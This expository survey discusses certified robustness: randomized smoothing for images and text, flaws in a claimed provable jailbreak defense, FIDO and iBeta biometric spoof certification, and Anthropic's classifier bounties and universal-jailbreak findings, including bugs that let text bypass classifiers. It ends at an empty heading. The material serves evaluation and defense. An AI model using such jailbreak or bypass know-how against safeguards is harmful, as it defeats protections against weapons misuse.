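The certificate describes an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies. In practice, a classifier might take only 100 votes and abstain unless the winner is clearly ahead. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained 12% of the time with 100 votes and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstention much more common without leaving the certified region. Suppose an image has a certified radius of 2σ and the attacker moves it 1.9σ towards a flat decision boundary. The right class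 still wins the ideal vote, but with only 54%. With two classes and a 0.1% risk of error, the classifier needs at least 67 of 100 votes for one class to return an answer, so it would abstain more than 99% of the time. If abstaining counts as a failure, the defender needs a smaller radius, within which the winner keeps a clear lead.

The 0.1% risk applies to each image, so it adds up over a test set. Only images whose true radius is smaller than the one claimed can receive a false certificate. If 5,000 of 10,000 test images fall in this group, the procedure could produce up to five false certificates on average, or 0.05% of the test set, and the chance of at least one could be as high as 99.3%. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction that, at 95% confidence, lowers the certified accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points for 10,000 images and about 0.6 points for 500. Repeated runs on one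 image are more worrying, because someone who can submit the same fragile image 1,000 times may have up to a 63% chance of getting a false certificate for it.

### Results on ImageNet

Smoothing gave the first certificates for classifiers of full-size ImageNet photographs. The network has to learn to recognize noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with the same noise that they later used for voting. These are its certified accuracies on 500 test images:

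| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros come from the ceiling of 3.81σ. With σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote can't certify a radius above 0.95. More noise raises the ceiling but makes the photographs harder to recognize.

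The headline result in 2019, 49% at radius 0.5, comes from only 500 images. The 95% lower bound on the certified accuracy for new photographs from the same source is therefore about 45%, and the worst-case error rate could be as high as 55%. Later systems first remove the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images, and then classify the result with a large transformer. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, measured 51.6% at radius 0.5 for such a system with 10,000 votes per image. Nicholas Carlini and others had reported 71% for the same kind of system in 2022. Certificates that need no sampling still give much lower certified accuracy on ImageNet. The best that Zargarbashi and colleagues list is 41.2% at a radius of only 0.14, for a Lipschitz network with two billion parameters. In their own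 test, a smoothed ResNet-50 reached 56.1% at that radius.

An L2 radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel value by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 values by about 8 steps each. A radius of 0.5, spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a photograph, allows a change of only a third of a step per value. The certificate therefore provides almost no guarantee against attacks with the usual L∞ budget of 4/255, and the gap between the two budgets grows with the number of pixels.

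Measured robustness is often much better than the certificates. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the gap to the smoothness that networks gain from training with noise, which the theorem ignores. The steepest slope that a gradient search found near the test images was 235 for an ordinary 110-layer network and 19 for one trained with noise of σ = 0.5. Putting such estimates into the radius formula brings the resulting accuracy curve closer to the accuracy under PGD, but it doesn't give a certificate, because the search may have missed a steeper slope. An upper bound on the slope that is easy to prove, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, was nearly 10 billion for the noise-trained network.

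### Fewer votes

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) points out that a fixed 100,000 votes is wasteful when the question is only whether an image is robust at a given radius, because a few votes are often enough to answer it. If 100,000 are not enough, the tester can't just draw more, because she has already used up the 0.1% risk of error.

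Confidence sequences, which allow a tester to look at the results at any time, solve both problems. One of Voráček's versions computes a new bound only when the number of votes reaches a power of two. At 2ᵏ votes it uses a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of the permitted risk, so the total never exceeds the permitted risk, however long the voting lasts. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and the tester wants a radius of 0.5, which requires p_A to be above Φ(1), or 84.1%. At the 64th vote, k is 6, so the bound uses 1/42 of the permitted 0.1% risk. If all 64 votes agree, the lower bound is 84.7% and the tester can stop. An image with p_A close to 84.1% will still need many votes, but most images are not that close.

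The procedure also certifies less than it could because it assumes that every dissenting vote goes to a single rival. If 45% of the votes go to A, 10% to the runner-up and the rest are scattered among other classes, the procedure abstains, while the full formula gives a radius of 0.58σ. To use the full formula, the tester must also bound p_B and identify the runner-up from the votes themselves. Delattre and colleagues show that dividing the risk of error between two bounds is then not valid, and they say that earlier papers, including Voráček's, made this mistake. Dividing it among all 1,000 ImageNet classes is valid but makes each bound looser. They instead use a first round of votes to merge the unpopular classes into one group, which typically leaves three to five bounds to compute.

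### Noise inside a transformer

The first ImageNet certificates came from PixelDP, a method that Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues based on differential privacy. Differential privacy was invented to limit what a published statistic can reveal about any one person. In PixelDP it limits what a small change to an image can do to a randomized answer. If two images are within distance L of each other, the probability of any outcome on one is at most e^τ times its probability on the other, plus a small allowance s. An attack can therefore reduce A's share to no less than (p_A − s)/e^τ and raise B's to no more than e^τ · p_B + s, so A still wins if

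p_A > e^(2τ) · p_B + (1 + e^τ) · s

With two classes and the common settings τ = 1 and s = 0.05, the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 2.54L and A needs 90.3% of the votes. With the same noise and votes, Cohen and colleagues' theorem certifies a radius of 3.3L instead of L.

PixelDP can also add its noise inside the network, after a layer whose response to changes in its input has a known limit. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, studied where to add the noise in a transformer. Standard attention has no such global limit, so they added the noise just before the first attention layer, after the linear step that converts each patch of the image into a list of numbers. When they added it after an attention layer, the network became insensitive to it during training, and accuracy didn't fall at any noise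 level, but nothing could be certified.

Gaussian noise worked in the earlier position, but Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, did not. Even at the lowest noise level, Laplace noise reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 28.9%, compared with 84.8% for Gaussian noise. Yan and colleagues traced this to the rule that limits the layer's response. For Laplace noise, PixelDP limits a sum of absolute weights, which in this transformer shrank the weights about 123 times as much as the Gaussian rule did and left the signal about 4% as strong as the noise. Under the Gaussian rule, accuracy with Laplace noise recovered to 85.5%, but the old privacy proof no longer applied. A simple conversion would have required about a hundred times as much noise, so Yan and colleagues adapted a more direct proof, which needs 1.47 times the standard deviation of Gaussian noise for the same guarantee.

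The certified radii are small. The repaired CIFAR-10 transformer has a certified accuracy of 69.1% at an L2 radius of 0.02 and 64.3% at 0.03, and the larger radius is equivalent to changing a single pixel value by less than 8 steps. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 61% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.25. Yan and colleagues used a small transformer and only 300 votes per image, and they present their result as filling a gap in the theory. They still recommend Gaussian noise to anyone who wants only L2 robustness.

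### A guarantee on average

Even a few thousand votes per image may be too slow for a large service. In November 2026 Zargarbashi and colleagues proposed a "proxy certificate" that makes the decision with a single run of the network. It adds noise to the image once and approves the image if the network's confidence is above a threshold. The threshold comes from a few hundred calibration images, on which the full voting procedure has already been run. The calibration looks for the lowest threshold that satisfies

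(1 + number of uncertified images approved) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ)

where n is the number of calibration images and r the radius. The right-hand side is stricter than 5% because an attacker may move the image by up to r to get it approved, and the smoothing theorem limits how much that can help her. For σ = 0.5, it is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14 and 0.4% at 0.5. At 0.75 it is 0.08%, which takes at least 1,200 calibration images. The experiments used between 200 and 500, which explains why this version has no result at that radius.

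The guarantee is that, on average over future images and calibration sets, at most 5% of images will be approved although an attack has changed their classification. On a ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5, the cost and the results were:

| Method | Runs per image | Certified accuracy at 0.14 | Certified accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full voting | 2,000 | 56.1% | 47.6% |
| Proxy alone | 51 | 48.5% | 28.0% |

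The proxy uses 50 of its 51 runs to choose the label by vote. Using full voting only for the images that the proxy rejects takes 829 runs at a radius of 0.14 and accepts slightly more images than full voting alone.

"Certified" is a weaker guarantee in the second row. The 5% limit on false approvals is a share of all images, not just the approved ones. At a radius of 0.5, the proxy approves 29% of images, so the guarantee would allow up to 17% of those approvals to be false. The measured rate was much lower, at 0.26% of all images. Because the guarantee is an average, false approvals can still be common for some class of images. The guarantee also doesn't protect against an attacker who chooses the starting image. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that attackers can't do this, and they suggest uses such as auditing large collections of data.

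### Certificates for text

Adding Gaussian noise to a word makes no sense, so smoothing for text drops random words and takes a vote over the shortened copies. Strictly, it drops tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. Suppose that a text has N tokens, each copy keeps k of them at random, and an attacker replaces r tokens. The chance that a copy contains none of the replaced tokens is

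ρ = C(N − r, k) ÷ C(N, k)

Such a copy is the same as it would have been without the attack, so the network's vote on it is the same too. At worst, every other copy switches from A to B. A's share then falls by 1 − ρ and B's rises by 1 − ρ, so A is sure to win if

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ)

If a sentence has 20 tokens and each copy keeps four, then ρ is 0.8 for one replaced token, and A needs a lead of more than 40 points. For two, ρ is 0.63 and the lead must be more than 74 points. For three, ρ is 0.49 and the lead would have to exceed 100 points, so even a unanimous vote can't certify the sentence against three replacements. Keeping fewer tokens would increase the possible radius, but the network would have less information for classifying each copy.

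The radius here is a number of tokens, which has little to do with meaning. Replacing one token can reverse what a sentence says, and the certificate then guarantees that the classifier will keep an answer that is now wrong. A paraphrase may replace nearly every token and so fall outside the radius. The proof above also compares only texts of equal length, so it covers replaced words but not added ones. Another form of smoothing replaces words with random synonyms, and its certificates cover only swaps within a fixed synonym list.

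Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics, using certificates that count insertions, deletions and replacements as edits. Certified accuracy was 84.7% for one edit, 60.3% for three and 14.5% for five. News topics are an easy case because many words in a story indicate the same topic.

### An attempt to certify against jailbreaks

In February 2026, *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues) applied this idea to language models. The defense hides random tokens of the user's request, keeps the system's instructions intact, and votes on whether the model refuses. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to handle incomplete requests. They report a median certified radius of eight tokens in their preferred setting, which keeps 70% of the tokens.

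The paper's proof doesn't support that radius. The main theorem requires a lead of more than 1 − 2ρ, but the proof gives 2 − 2ρ, the condition derived above. When copies keep 70% of the tokens, ρ is 0.3 for a single replaced token. The correct condition requires a lead of more than 140 points, which is impossible, so this setting can't certify even one token.

The theorem as stated fails for a model that refuses every request that lacks a particular trigger word. Without the trigger, all the votes are for refusal, a lead of 100 points, so the theorem would certify the request against one replacement. But if an attacker replaces one token with the trigger, 70% of the copies contain it and the majority no longer refuses. The paper itself describes such a model to argue that its bound can't be improved.

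A valid certificate for even one replaced token requires copies that keep fewer than half of the tokens. Keeping 10% could certify at most six replacements, but Cheng and colleagues report a median of 28 for that setting. Keeping 10% also reduced the model's score on a general knowledge test to 34.2%, from 67.9% with 70% kept. The gradient-based attack GCG usually adds a suffix of about 20 tokens, so even a corrected certificate would probably not cover it.

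The measured attack success rates don't depend on the theorem. With 70% of tokens kept, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and two other known attacks had similarly low success rates. The defense may therefore be useful, but these results cover only particular attacks, and adaptive attacks have broken other language-model defenses that had similar results.

### Certificates on attacked inputs

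Cullen and colleagues argue that even a correct certificate offers less security than its name suggests. A wrong answer has a certified radius too, although papers often describe the radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Suppose a clean image is 1.0 away from a flat boundary and an attacker moves it 1.8 in that direction. It is now 0.8 past the boundary, and the smoothed classifier will give it the wrong label with a certificate of almost 0.8. Someone who sees only the altered image can't tell from the certificate that the label is wrong. Attacked images may tend to have smaller radii because they lie close to boundaries, but Cullen and colleagues note that no theory supports using small radii to detect attacks.

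They also point out that certificates can help an attacker. If she sees a radius of 1.0 on the original image, she knows not to waste queries on smaller changes. Once she has a misclassified image, she can use its certificate to work out how far she can move it back towards the original while keeping it misclassified. In the example, this would reduce her change from 1.8 to about 1.0 in one step, whereas Boundary Attack would need many queries. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This would hinder a black-box attacker, but one with white-box access can run the vote and compute the certificates herself.

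Supporters of certification can reply that the guarantee has always applied only to clean inputs and a stated threat model. If the attacker may change an image by at most r, and the received image has a valid certificate of at least r, then the original lies within the certified region and would have received the same answer. In the example, the attacker moved the image by 1.8. A defender who had allowed for changes of that size would have rejected a certificate of 0.8. If the defender had allowed for only 0.5, the attack was outside the threat model. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant when the attacker respects the limit. Even an attacker guided by certificates can't find an adversarial example inside the certified radius.

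The reply works for certified accuracy on a test set. It is weaker for a single image in use, because the classifier may have been wrong about the original and a real attacker need not stay within the limit. Cullen and colleagues worry most about operators who see the word "guaranteed" and decide they need no other protection.

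## Laboratory certification of face and fingerprint spoof detection

Makers of fingerprint readers and face-recognition software can already get a certificate based on a maximum attack success rate. In these attacks, called presentation attacks, someone shows a biometric sensor a fake, such as a printed photograph, a paper mask or a fingerprint cast in gelatin. A laboratory makes a fixed set of fakes, tries each one a fixed number of times and counts how many attempts succeed. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, certifies the product if the success rate is low enough.

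### Species and error rates

The vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), an international standard better known by its number, 30107-3. A species is a class of fakes that all follow the same recipe and differ only in whose face or finger they copy. Fingerprints cast from one gelatin recipe form a species, and a different gelatin recipe makes another. Three of the standard's error rates matter most here:

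- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of presentations of one species that the spoof detector takes for a real person.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of real people's presentations that the detector takes for attacks.
- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of presentations of one species that the complete system accepts. For this, the fake must get past the spoof detector and also match the face or finger on record.

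A detector that rejected everybody would have an APCER of zero, so an APCER means little without the BPCER beside it.

The standard keeps species separate because an average can hide a total failure. In its example, two systems are each tested against ten species. The first detects every fake from nine species and none from the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The second detects 85% of the fakes from each species. The first has the better average, but an attacker who learns about the tenth species can get in every time. The standard therefore summarizes species that take similar skill and resources by using the rate for the most successful one.

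No laboratory can test every species. The thickness, moisture, temperature and age of a fake fingerprint all affect the detector, and ISO/IEC estimate that one could easily define tens of thousands of species from current materials alone. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the resulting rates still wouldn't apply to new materials. Another laboratory might also get a different rate for the same species, because the results depend heavily on the tester's skill. The standard therefore sets out how to test and report, but it has no pass mark and excludes assessment of a system's overall security.

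### The FIDO test

Certification programs set the pass marks. The FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* lists version 4.1 of the *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) as the active version. It covers biometric components of devices, such as the fingerprint reader in a phone, and remote face verification, in which a service compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document.

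FIDO sorts attacks into three levels by the time, skill and equipment they take:

| Level | Time and skill | Face | Fingerprint | Species tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day, no expertise | Printed photograph, photograph on a phone | Printed image of a fingerprint | 6 |
| B | Up to a week, some proficiency | Paper mask, video of the person on a screen | Gelatin or silicone cast | 8 |
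| C | More than a week, experts | Silicone mask, 3D-printed face | High-resolution 3D-printed finger | None |

The laboratory recruits 15 people and makes one fake of each person for each of the 14 species, 210 in all. It checks the quality of the fakes, for example by trying them on a system without spoof detection. Then it presents each fake in ten transactions, for a total of 150 transactions per species and 2,100 in the whole test. A transaction is one complete verification, which ends when the system accepts or rejects the person and may include several attempts to capture a usable image. If the system doesn't respond to the fake at all, the attack counts as a failure.

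The table gives the largest number of successes with which a product can pass. The last column is the 95% upper confidence bound, calculated with the Clopper–Pearson method and treating every presentation as independent:

| Requirement | Limit | Most successes allowed | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device component, lower levels | 15% per species | 22 of 150 | 14.7% | 20.3% |
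| Device component, higher levels | 7% per species | 10 of 150 | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Remote face verification | 7% per species | 10 of 150 | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Remote face verification | 4% over all species | 84 of 2,100 | 4.0% | 4.8% |

So a product that just meets the 7% limit may have a true rate of 11% for that species. The 4.8% in the last row applies only to an attacker who picks one of the 14 species at random, which a sensible attacker would not do.

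Even 11% may be too low, because the 150 presentations of a species use only 15 fakes, ten times each. Repeated tries with one fake are not independent, just as variants of one attack template are not. In the extreme case, one fake succeeds all ten times and the other 14 never do. The laboratory then has one success among 15 independent results, and the upper bound is 28%.

Some products do far better than the limits require. The Paypers' *iProov's Dynamic Liveness solution earns FIDO Certification* reports that iProov's face verification product went through more than 10,000 tests at the laboratory Ingenium without a successful attack. If all 150 presentations of a species fail, the upper bound on its success rate is 2.0%. With only 15 independent results, the bound is 18%.

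### Two ways to apply a limit

FIDO is stricter about ordinary false accepts, in which the system mistakes one person's real face or finger for another's. At the highest device level, the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval for the false accept rate must be below 1 in 10,000. In FIDO's simulation of a test with 245 people and 298,900 comparisons, a product could have at most 23 false accepts and still pass, a rate of about 1 in 13,000.

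The spoof limit, by contrast, applies to the observed rate, with no allowance for chance. If FIDO used the 80% rule here too, a product could let through at most 7 of 150 presentations under the 7% limit, instead of 10. At 95% confidence, the maximum would be 5.

The FIDO Alliance says manufacturers will aim well below the limit so that they don't fail certification through bad luck. This is plausible for a product that is equally weak against every species. If each species had a true success rate of 7% and presentations were independent, the product would have a 52% chance of passing on any one species but only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing on all 14. The manufacturer of a product with a single weak spot has less reason to aim low. If one species works 10% of the time and the others never work, the product still passes in about 11% of tests.

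The test also favors the manufacturer because the laboratory must give it the recipes and materials "well in advance of testing". The manufacturer could therefore tune the detector to the 14 species used in the test, whereas a real attacker can study the finished product before choosing a recipe. The test is still partly adaptive, since at least four of the eight level B species must be tailored to the product's technology.

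### Five tries

FIDO requires remote face verification services to limit each user to five transactions. If each try succeeds with probability 7%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 30%

At the upper bound of 11%, the chance is 44%. If a phone also allowed five tries before asking for a PIN, a component that just met the 15% limit would give an attacker a 56% chance.

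These figures assume that attempts are independent, so they may be higher than the rates in practice. If one fake in 15 always works and the others never do, an attacker with one fake has a 6.7% chance of success no matter how many times she presents it. FIDO gives this product the same score as one with independent attempts and the same average success rate. The laboratory's log would show the difference, but the certificate for a device component records only the level the product reached and its threshold.

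The five-try limit also protects less than it seems to. FIDO assumes that anyone can easily buy a sample of the product, so an attacker can perfect her spoofing method on her own phone, with copies of her own finger, before using any of the five tries on the victim's phone. An attacker with photographs of 1,000 people may not care whose account she gets into. If each try independently had a 7% chance of success, she could expect to get into about 300 of the 1,000 accounts with five tries on each.

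### iBeta's levels

The testing company iBeta uses much lower limits. iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022) describes two levels of its test based on ISO/IEC 30107-3. These are the rules for products that only detect fakes and don't match identities:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical fakes | Photographs, paper masks, short videos | Silicone, latex or resin masks |
| Materials budget per species | $30 | $300 |
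| People and species | 10 people, 6 species | 10 people, 5 species |
| Presentations | 900 | 750 |
| Successes allowed | 0% | 1% |

The materials budget does the job that ε does for images, since it limits the attacker in a unit that anyone can check.

With no successes in 900 presentations, the upper confidence bound on the success rate is 0.33% for an attacker who picks a species at random. At Level 2, the 1% limit allows seven successes in 750 presentations, for an upper bound of 1.7%. If the limit applies to the total and each species has an equal share of the presentations, all seven successes could come from one species. Its observed rate would then be 4.7%, with an upper bound of 8.6%. That bound isn't far below the 11% for a product that just meets FIDO's 7% limit.

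The two programs also define their levels differently. iBeta puts silicone masks in Level 2, while FIDO puts them in level C, which it doesn't test. However, FIDO tests more species and more people, and it always tests whether the complete system accepts the fake as a particular person. A "level 2" result from one program therefore can't substitute for one from the other. Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up* reports that iBeta has since added a Level 3 for more sophisticated attacks, starting with faces.

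Buyers often believe that these levels are part of the ISO standard, a belief that VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* calls the industry's most repeated mistake. iBeta itself attributes the two levels to the standard in its 2022 description, but it also explains that no product can be "ISO certified" because the standard sets no limit to meet.

### Why a percentage is possible here

FIDO can set a maximum percentage of successful attacks because it fixes the attack procedure before the successes are counted. Its rules specify the number of species, people and presentations, and the laboratory records every recipe for making the fakes. The results are therefore a sample from a known procedure, and the binomial method can bound that procedure's success rate if the tester allows for the repeated use of each fake.

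The attacker must also make a physical object and present it to a sensor, and the system locks her out after a few tries. A black-box attack on an image classifier may take tens of thousands of queries, which is too many to make by pressing gelatin fingers against a phone's sensor.

The measured attack success rate covers only the species tested. FIDO excludes all level C attacks, identical twins, and fingerprint molds made by pressing the victim's finger directly into silicone. New species appear as materials and software improve, and FIDO expects to move attacks to lower levels as knowledge of them spreads. For example, a deepfake video animated from a single photograph now counts as level A if the tool is cheap and easy to get. ISO/IEC also warn that even slight changes to a product's hardware or software could make earlier measurements useless.

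### Injected video

An attacker can also bypass the camera and feed a recorded or synthetic video directly into the verification software. ISO/IEC 30107-3 doesn't cover this kind of attack, called an injection attack, because it covers only what happens at the sensor. Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* calls these attacks the biometrics industry's principal fear in 2026, while Ingenium's Allgrove describes spoof detection as "fairly mature". Okunytė (2026) reports in *This Android toolkit feeds fake selfies to KYC systems* that criminals can use ready-made toolkits instead of writing the software themselves.

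Injection removes most of the conditions that let a laboratory put a percentage on attack success. The attacker no longer has to make an object, and she can reuse the same software against any number of accounts. She also controls every pixel the classifier receives, so the small digital changes from earlier sections become practical again. A service can make injection harder by projecting colored light onto the face in a random order or asking for a phrase the user couldn't have known in advance. A prepared video would then have the wrong colors or words, and the attacker would have to generate the right ones on the spot.

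For injection attacks, version 4.1 of the FIDO requirements only requires manufacturers to document their protections and the laboratory to check that documentation. The FIDO Alliance says later versions may include penetration tests. However, its *Face Verification* marketing page already lists injection attacks among the threats that the certification tests for, so a buyer who read only that page would reasonably assume that a laboratory had tried to inject a video.

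Other programs do test for injection attacks. Europe has a technical specification for these tests, CEN/TS 18099, and Biometric Update's *Unissey levels up biometric injection attack detection certification* describes its international counterpart as still a working draft. In October 2026, *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, 2026) reported that an Idemia product had blocked every injection attack in a laboratory assessment. As with spoof tests, this result applies only to the tools and methods the laboratory used, and attackers can change software faster than they can develop a new kind of mask. Demand for such tests is growing because some European providers of electronic trust services, such as digital signatures, must have their biometric systems tested by the end of 2026. According to *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack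 testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026), the rules cover presentation attacks, injection attacks and matching accuracy.

### A legal duty without a number

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. It sets no maximum success rate for attacks and doesn't specify which attacks to try or how often. The requirements were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

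Article 15 probably doesn't apply to most of the products that FIDO certifies, because the Act's list of high-risk biometric uses excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. It does apply to other systems, such as software that ranks job applicants and software that helps control a water supply. For a 7% limit to be meaningful for either of these, someone would first have to specify the attacks, the attacker's resources and the number of tries, as FIDO has done for fake faces and fingers.

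## Bounties, expert teams and real attackers against deployed classifiers

A company that puts a language model online can't fix the attacks and the number of tries in advance, as FIDO's laboratories do, because anyone with an account can type anything. Proofs are little help, because existing certificates for text cover only a few replaced tokens. Developers therefore ask people to attack the service and count what they find. This is called red-teaming. A program that pays for each finding is called a bounty.

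The best-documented example is a set of classifiers that Anthropic uses to screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The service blocks the answer when a classifier flags a conversation. Testers look mainly for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to most or all of a list of forbidden questions.

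### Ten thousand synthetic prompts

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. Claude wrote training examples from a list of principles that define allowed and forbidden content, and Anthropic used the examples to train one classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's answers. The company then generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective known attacks and some aimed at the classifiers. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

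If the prompts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure is about 4.0% to 4.8%. The large sample of 10,000 makes the interval narrow, but it applies only to prompts from the same generator. If the prompts were variants of 200 templates, and all variants of a template succeeded or failed together, the interval would be roughly 2% to 8%.

Anthropic has described this result in two ways. The 2025 announcement gives the share of all attempts that the system refused, 95.6%. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the share of otherwise successful attacks that the classifiers blocked, 94.9% (1 − 4.4/86). The two figures are close because 86% of the attempts succeeded on the unguarded model. If only 10% had succeeded, the same 4.4% success rate with classifiers would mean that they had blocked just over half of the otherwise successful attacks.

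False alarms matter as much here as they do for fingerprint readers. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

### A bounty and a public challenge

The bounty tested an earlier prototype, which refused harmless requests far more often. Participants had two months to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Anthropic counted 183 people as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded.

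None of the 183 participants succeeded, so the 95% upper bound on one participant's chance of success is 1.6%. If the true chance were that high, about 16 of 1,000 equally skilled and determined attackers would be expected to succeed against a deployed service.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, so a five-day challenge would have produced another published result of zero. Four people got through all eight in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

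The success rate depends on who counts as an attacker. Anthropic reports 339 participants and about 3,700 hours, but those 339 are the people who answered at least one question, out of 13,960 who tried. One universal jailbreak therefore gives a success rate of either 1 in 339 or 1 in 13,960, which differ by a factor of 41.

The challenge doesn't show that the public version was weaker than the prototype. If each serious participant had a 1 in 339 chance, a group of 183 would still have found nothing 58% of the time. (Anthropic's later summary places the universal jailbreak in the bounty, apparently treating the two programs as one.)

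Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also didn't intervene during the week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses. Other differences favored the defense. A real attacker has no deadline. She also doesn't need one method that answers every question, so by her standard four participants won the challenge.

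### One vulnerability instead of thirteen

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues presented a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Its first stage is a linear probe, a classifier that uses very little compute and reads the language model's internal activations while the model writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, which uses more compute and reads the answer together with the request. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries.

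Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs by a new measure, the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand red-teaming queries. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that answers more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The last column is calculated from their counts:

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand queries | 95% interval |
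|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. With one observed event, we can say with 95% confidence only that the expected number was between 0.025 and 5.6. Dividing these limits by 198 thousand queries gives the last row.

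The first and last intervals overlap for most of their length, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare the two counts directly. The final version received 22% of the two systems' combined queries. If both had the same true rate, each of the 14 vulnerabilities would have had a 22% chance of being found in the final version, and the chance of finding one or none there would be about 15%. The data favour the final version but don't establish that it is better. Together, the three newer designs had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a gap that large from the first design would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

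Even that comparison is imperfect, because the campaigns differed. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old ones for practice, raised the top reward to $35,000 and stopped charging queries against a credit. Practice material raises the chance of a discovery per query, while free queries probably lower it, because people can be less careful with them. The systems also guarded different Claude models. The first system in the table is a new implementation of the one from 2025. It refused 0.073% of production traffic, compared with the 0.38% reported for the original, so it was probably more permissive.

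### Why a discovery rate is not a success rate

The rate of 0.005 per thousand measures how many vulnerabilities were found per thousand queries to the final system, not how often a known attack works. The 198,000 queries were steps in a search that found one vulnerability, which by definition gets answers to at least six of the eight questions. Until Anthropic fixes the weakness, someone who knows the method therefore succeeds on at least 75% of them.

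The discovery rate measures how hard it is to find such a method, and it depends heavily on who is searching. If participants send twice as many hopeless queries, the rate halves even though the classifier hasn't changed. The rate also excludes attacks that got answers to five or fewer questions, though some of those answers may have been harmful.

Hours of work are similarly ambiguous. The person who found the single vulnerability reported spending 30 hours on it, but all the participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. An average over successful attackers leaves out everyone who worked just as long and failed. If discoveries came at a constant rate of one per 1,736 hours, a 30-hour effort would succeed less than 2% of the time, and ten people working 160 hours each would have a 60% chance of success as a group.

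The two-stage version shows how much the choice of attackers matters. In 569,000 queries, no bounty participant found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions. By the zero-success rule, their discovery rate for universal jailbreaks was at most about one per 190,000 queries. That bound applied only to the bounty's participants. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. In their summary of the final version, Anthropic's researchers wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but the two-stage version had looked equally good on the bounty results alone.

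Cunningham and colleagues also found during development that bugs in the surrounding software can act as jailbreaks. Even a perfect classifier can't flag harmful text if a bug keeps that part of the conversation from reaching it, and testing the classifier alone would not reveal the bug.

### The price of a first break

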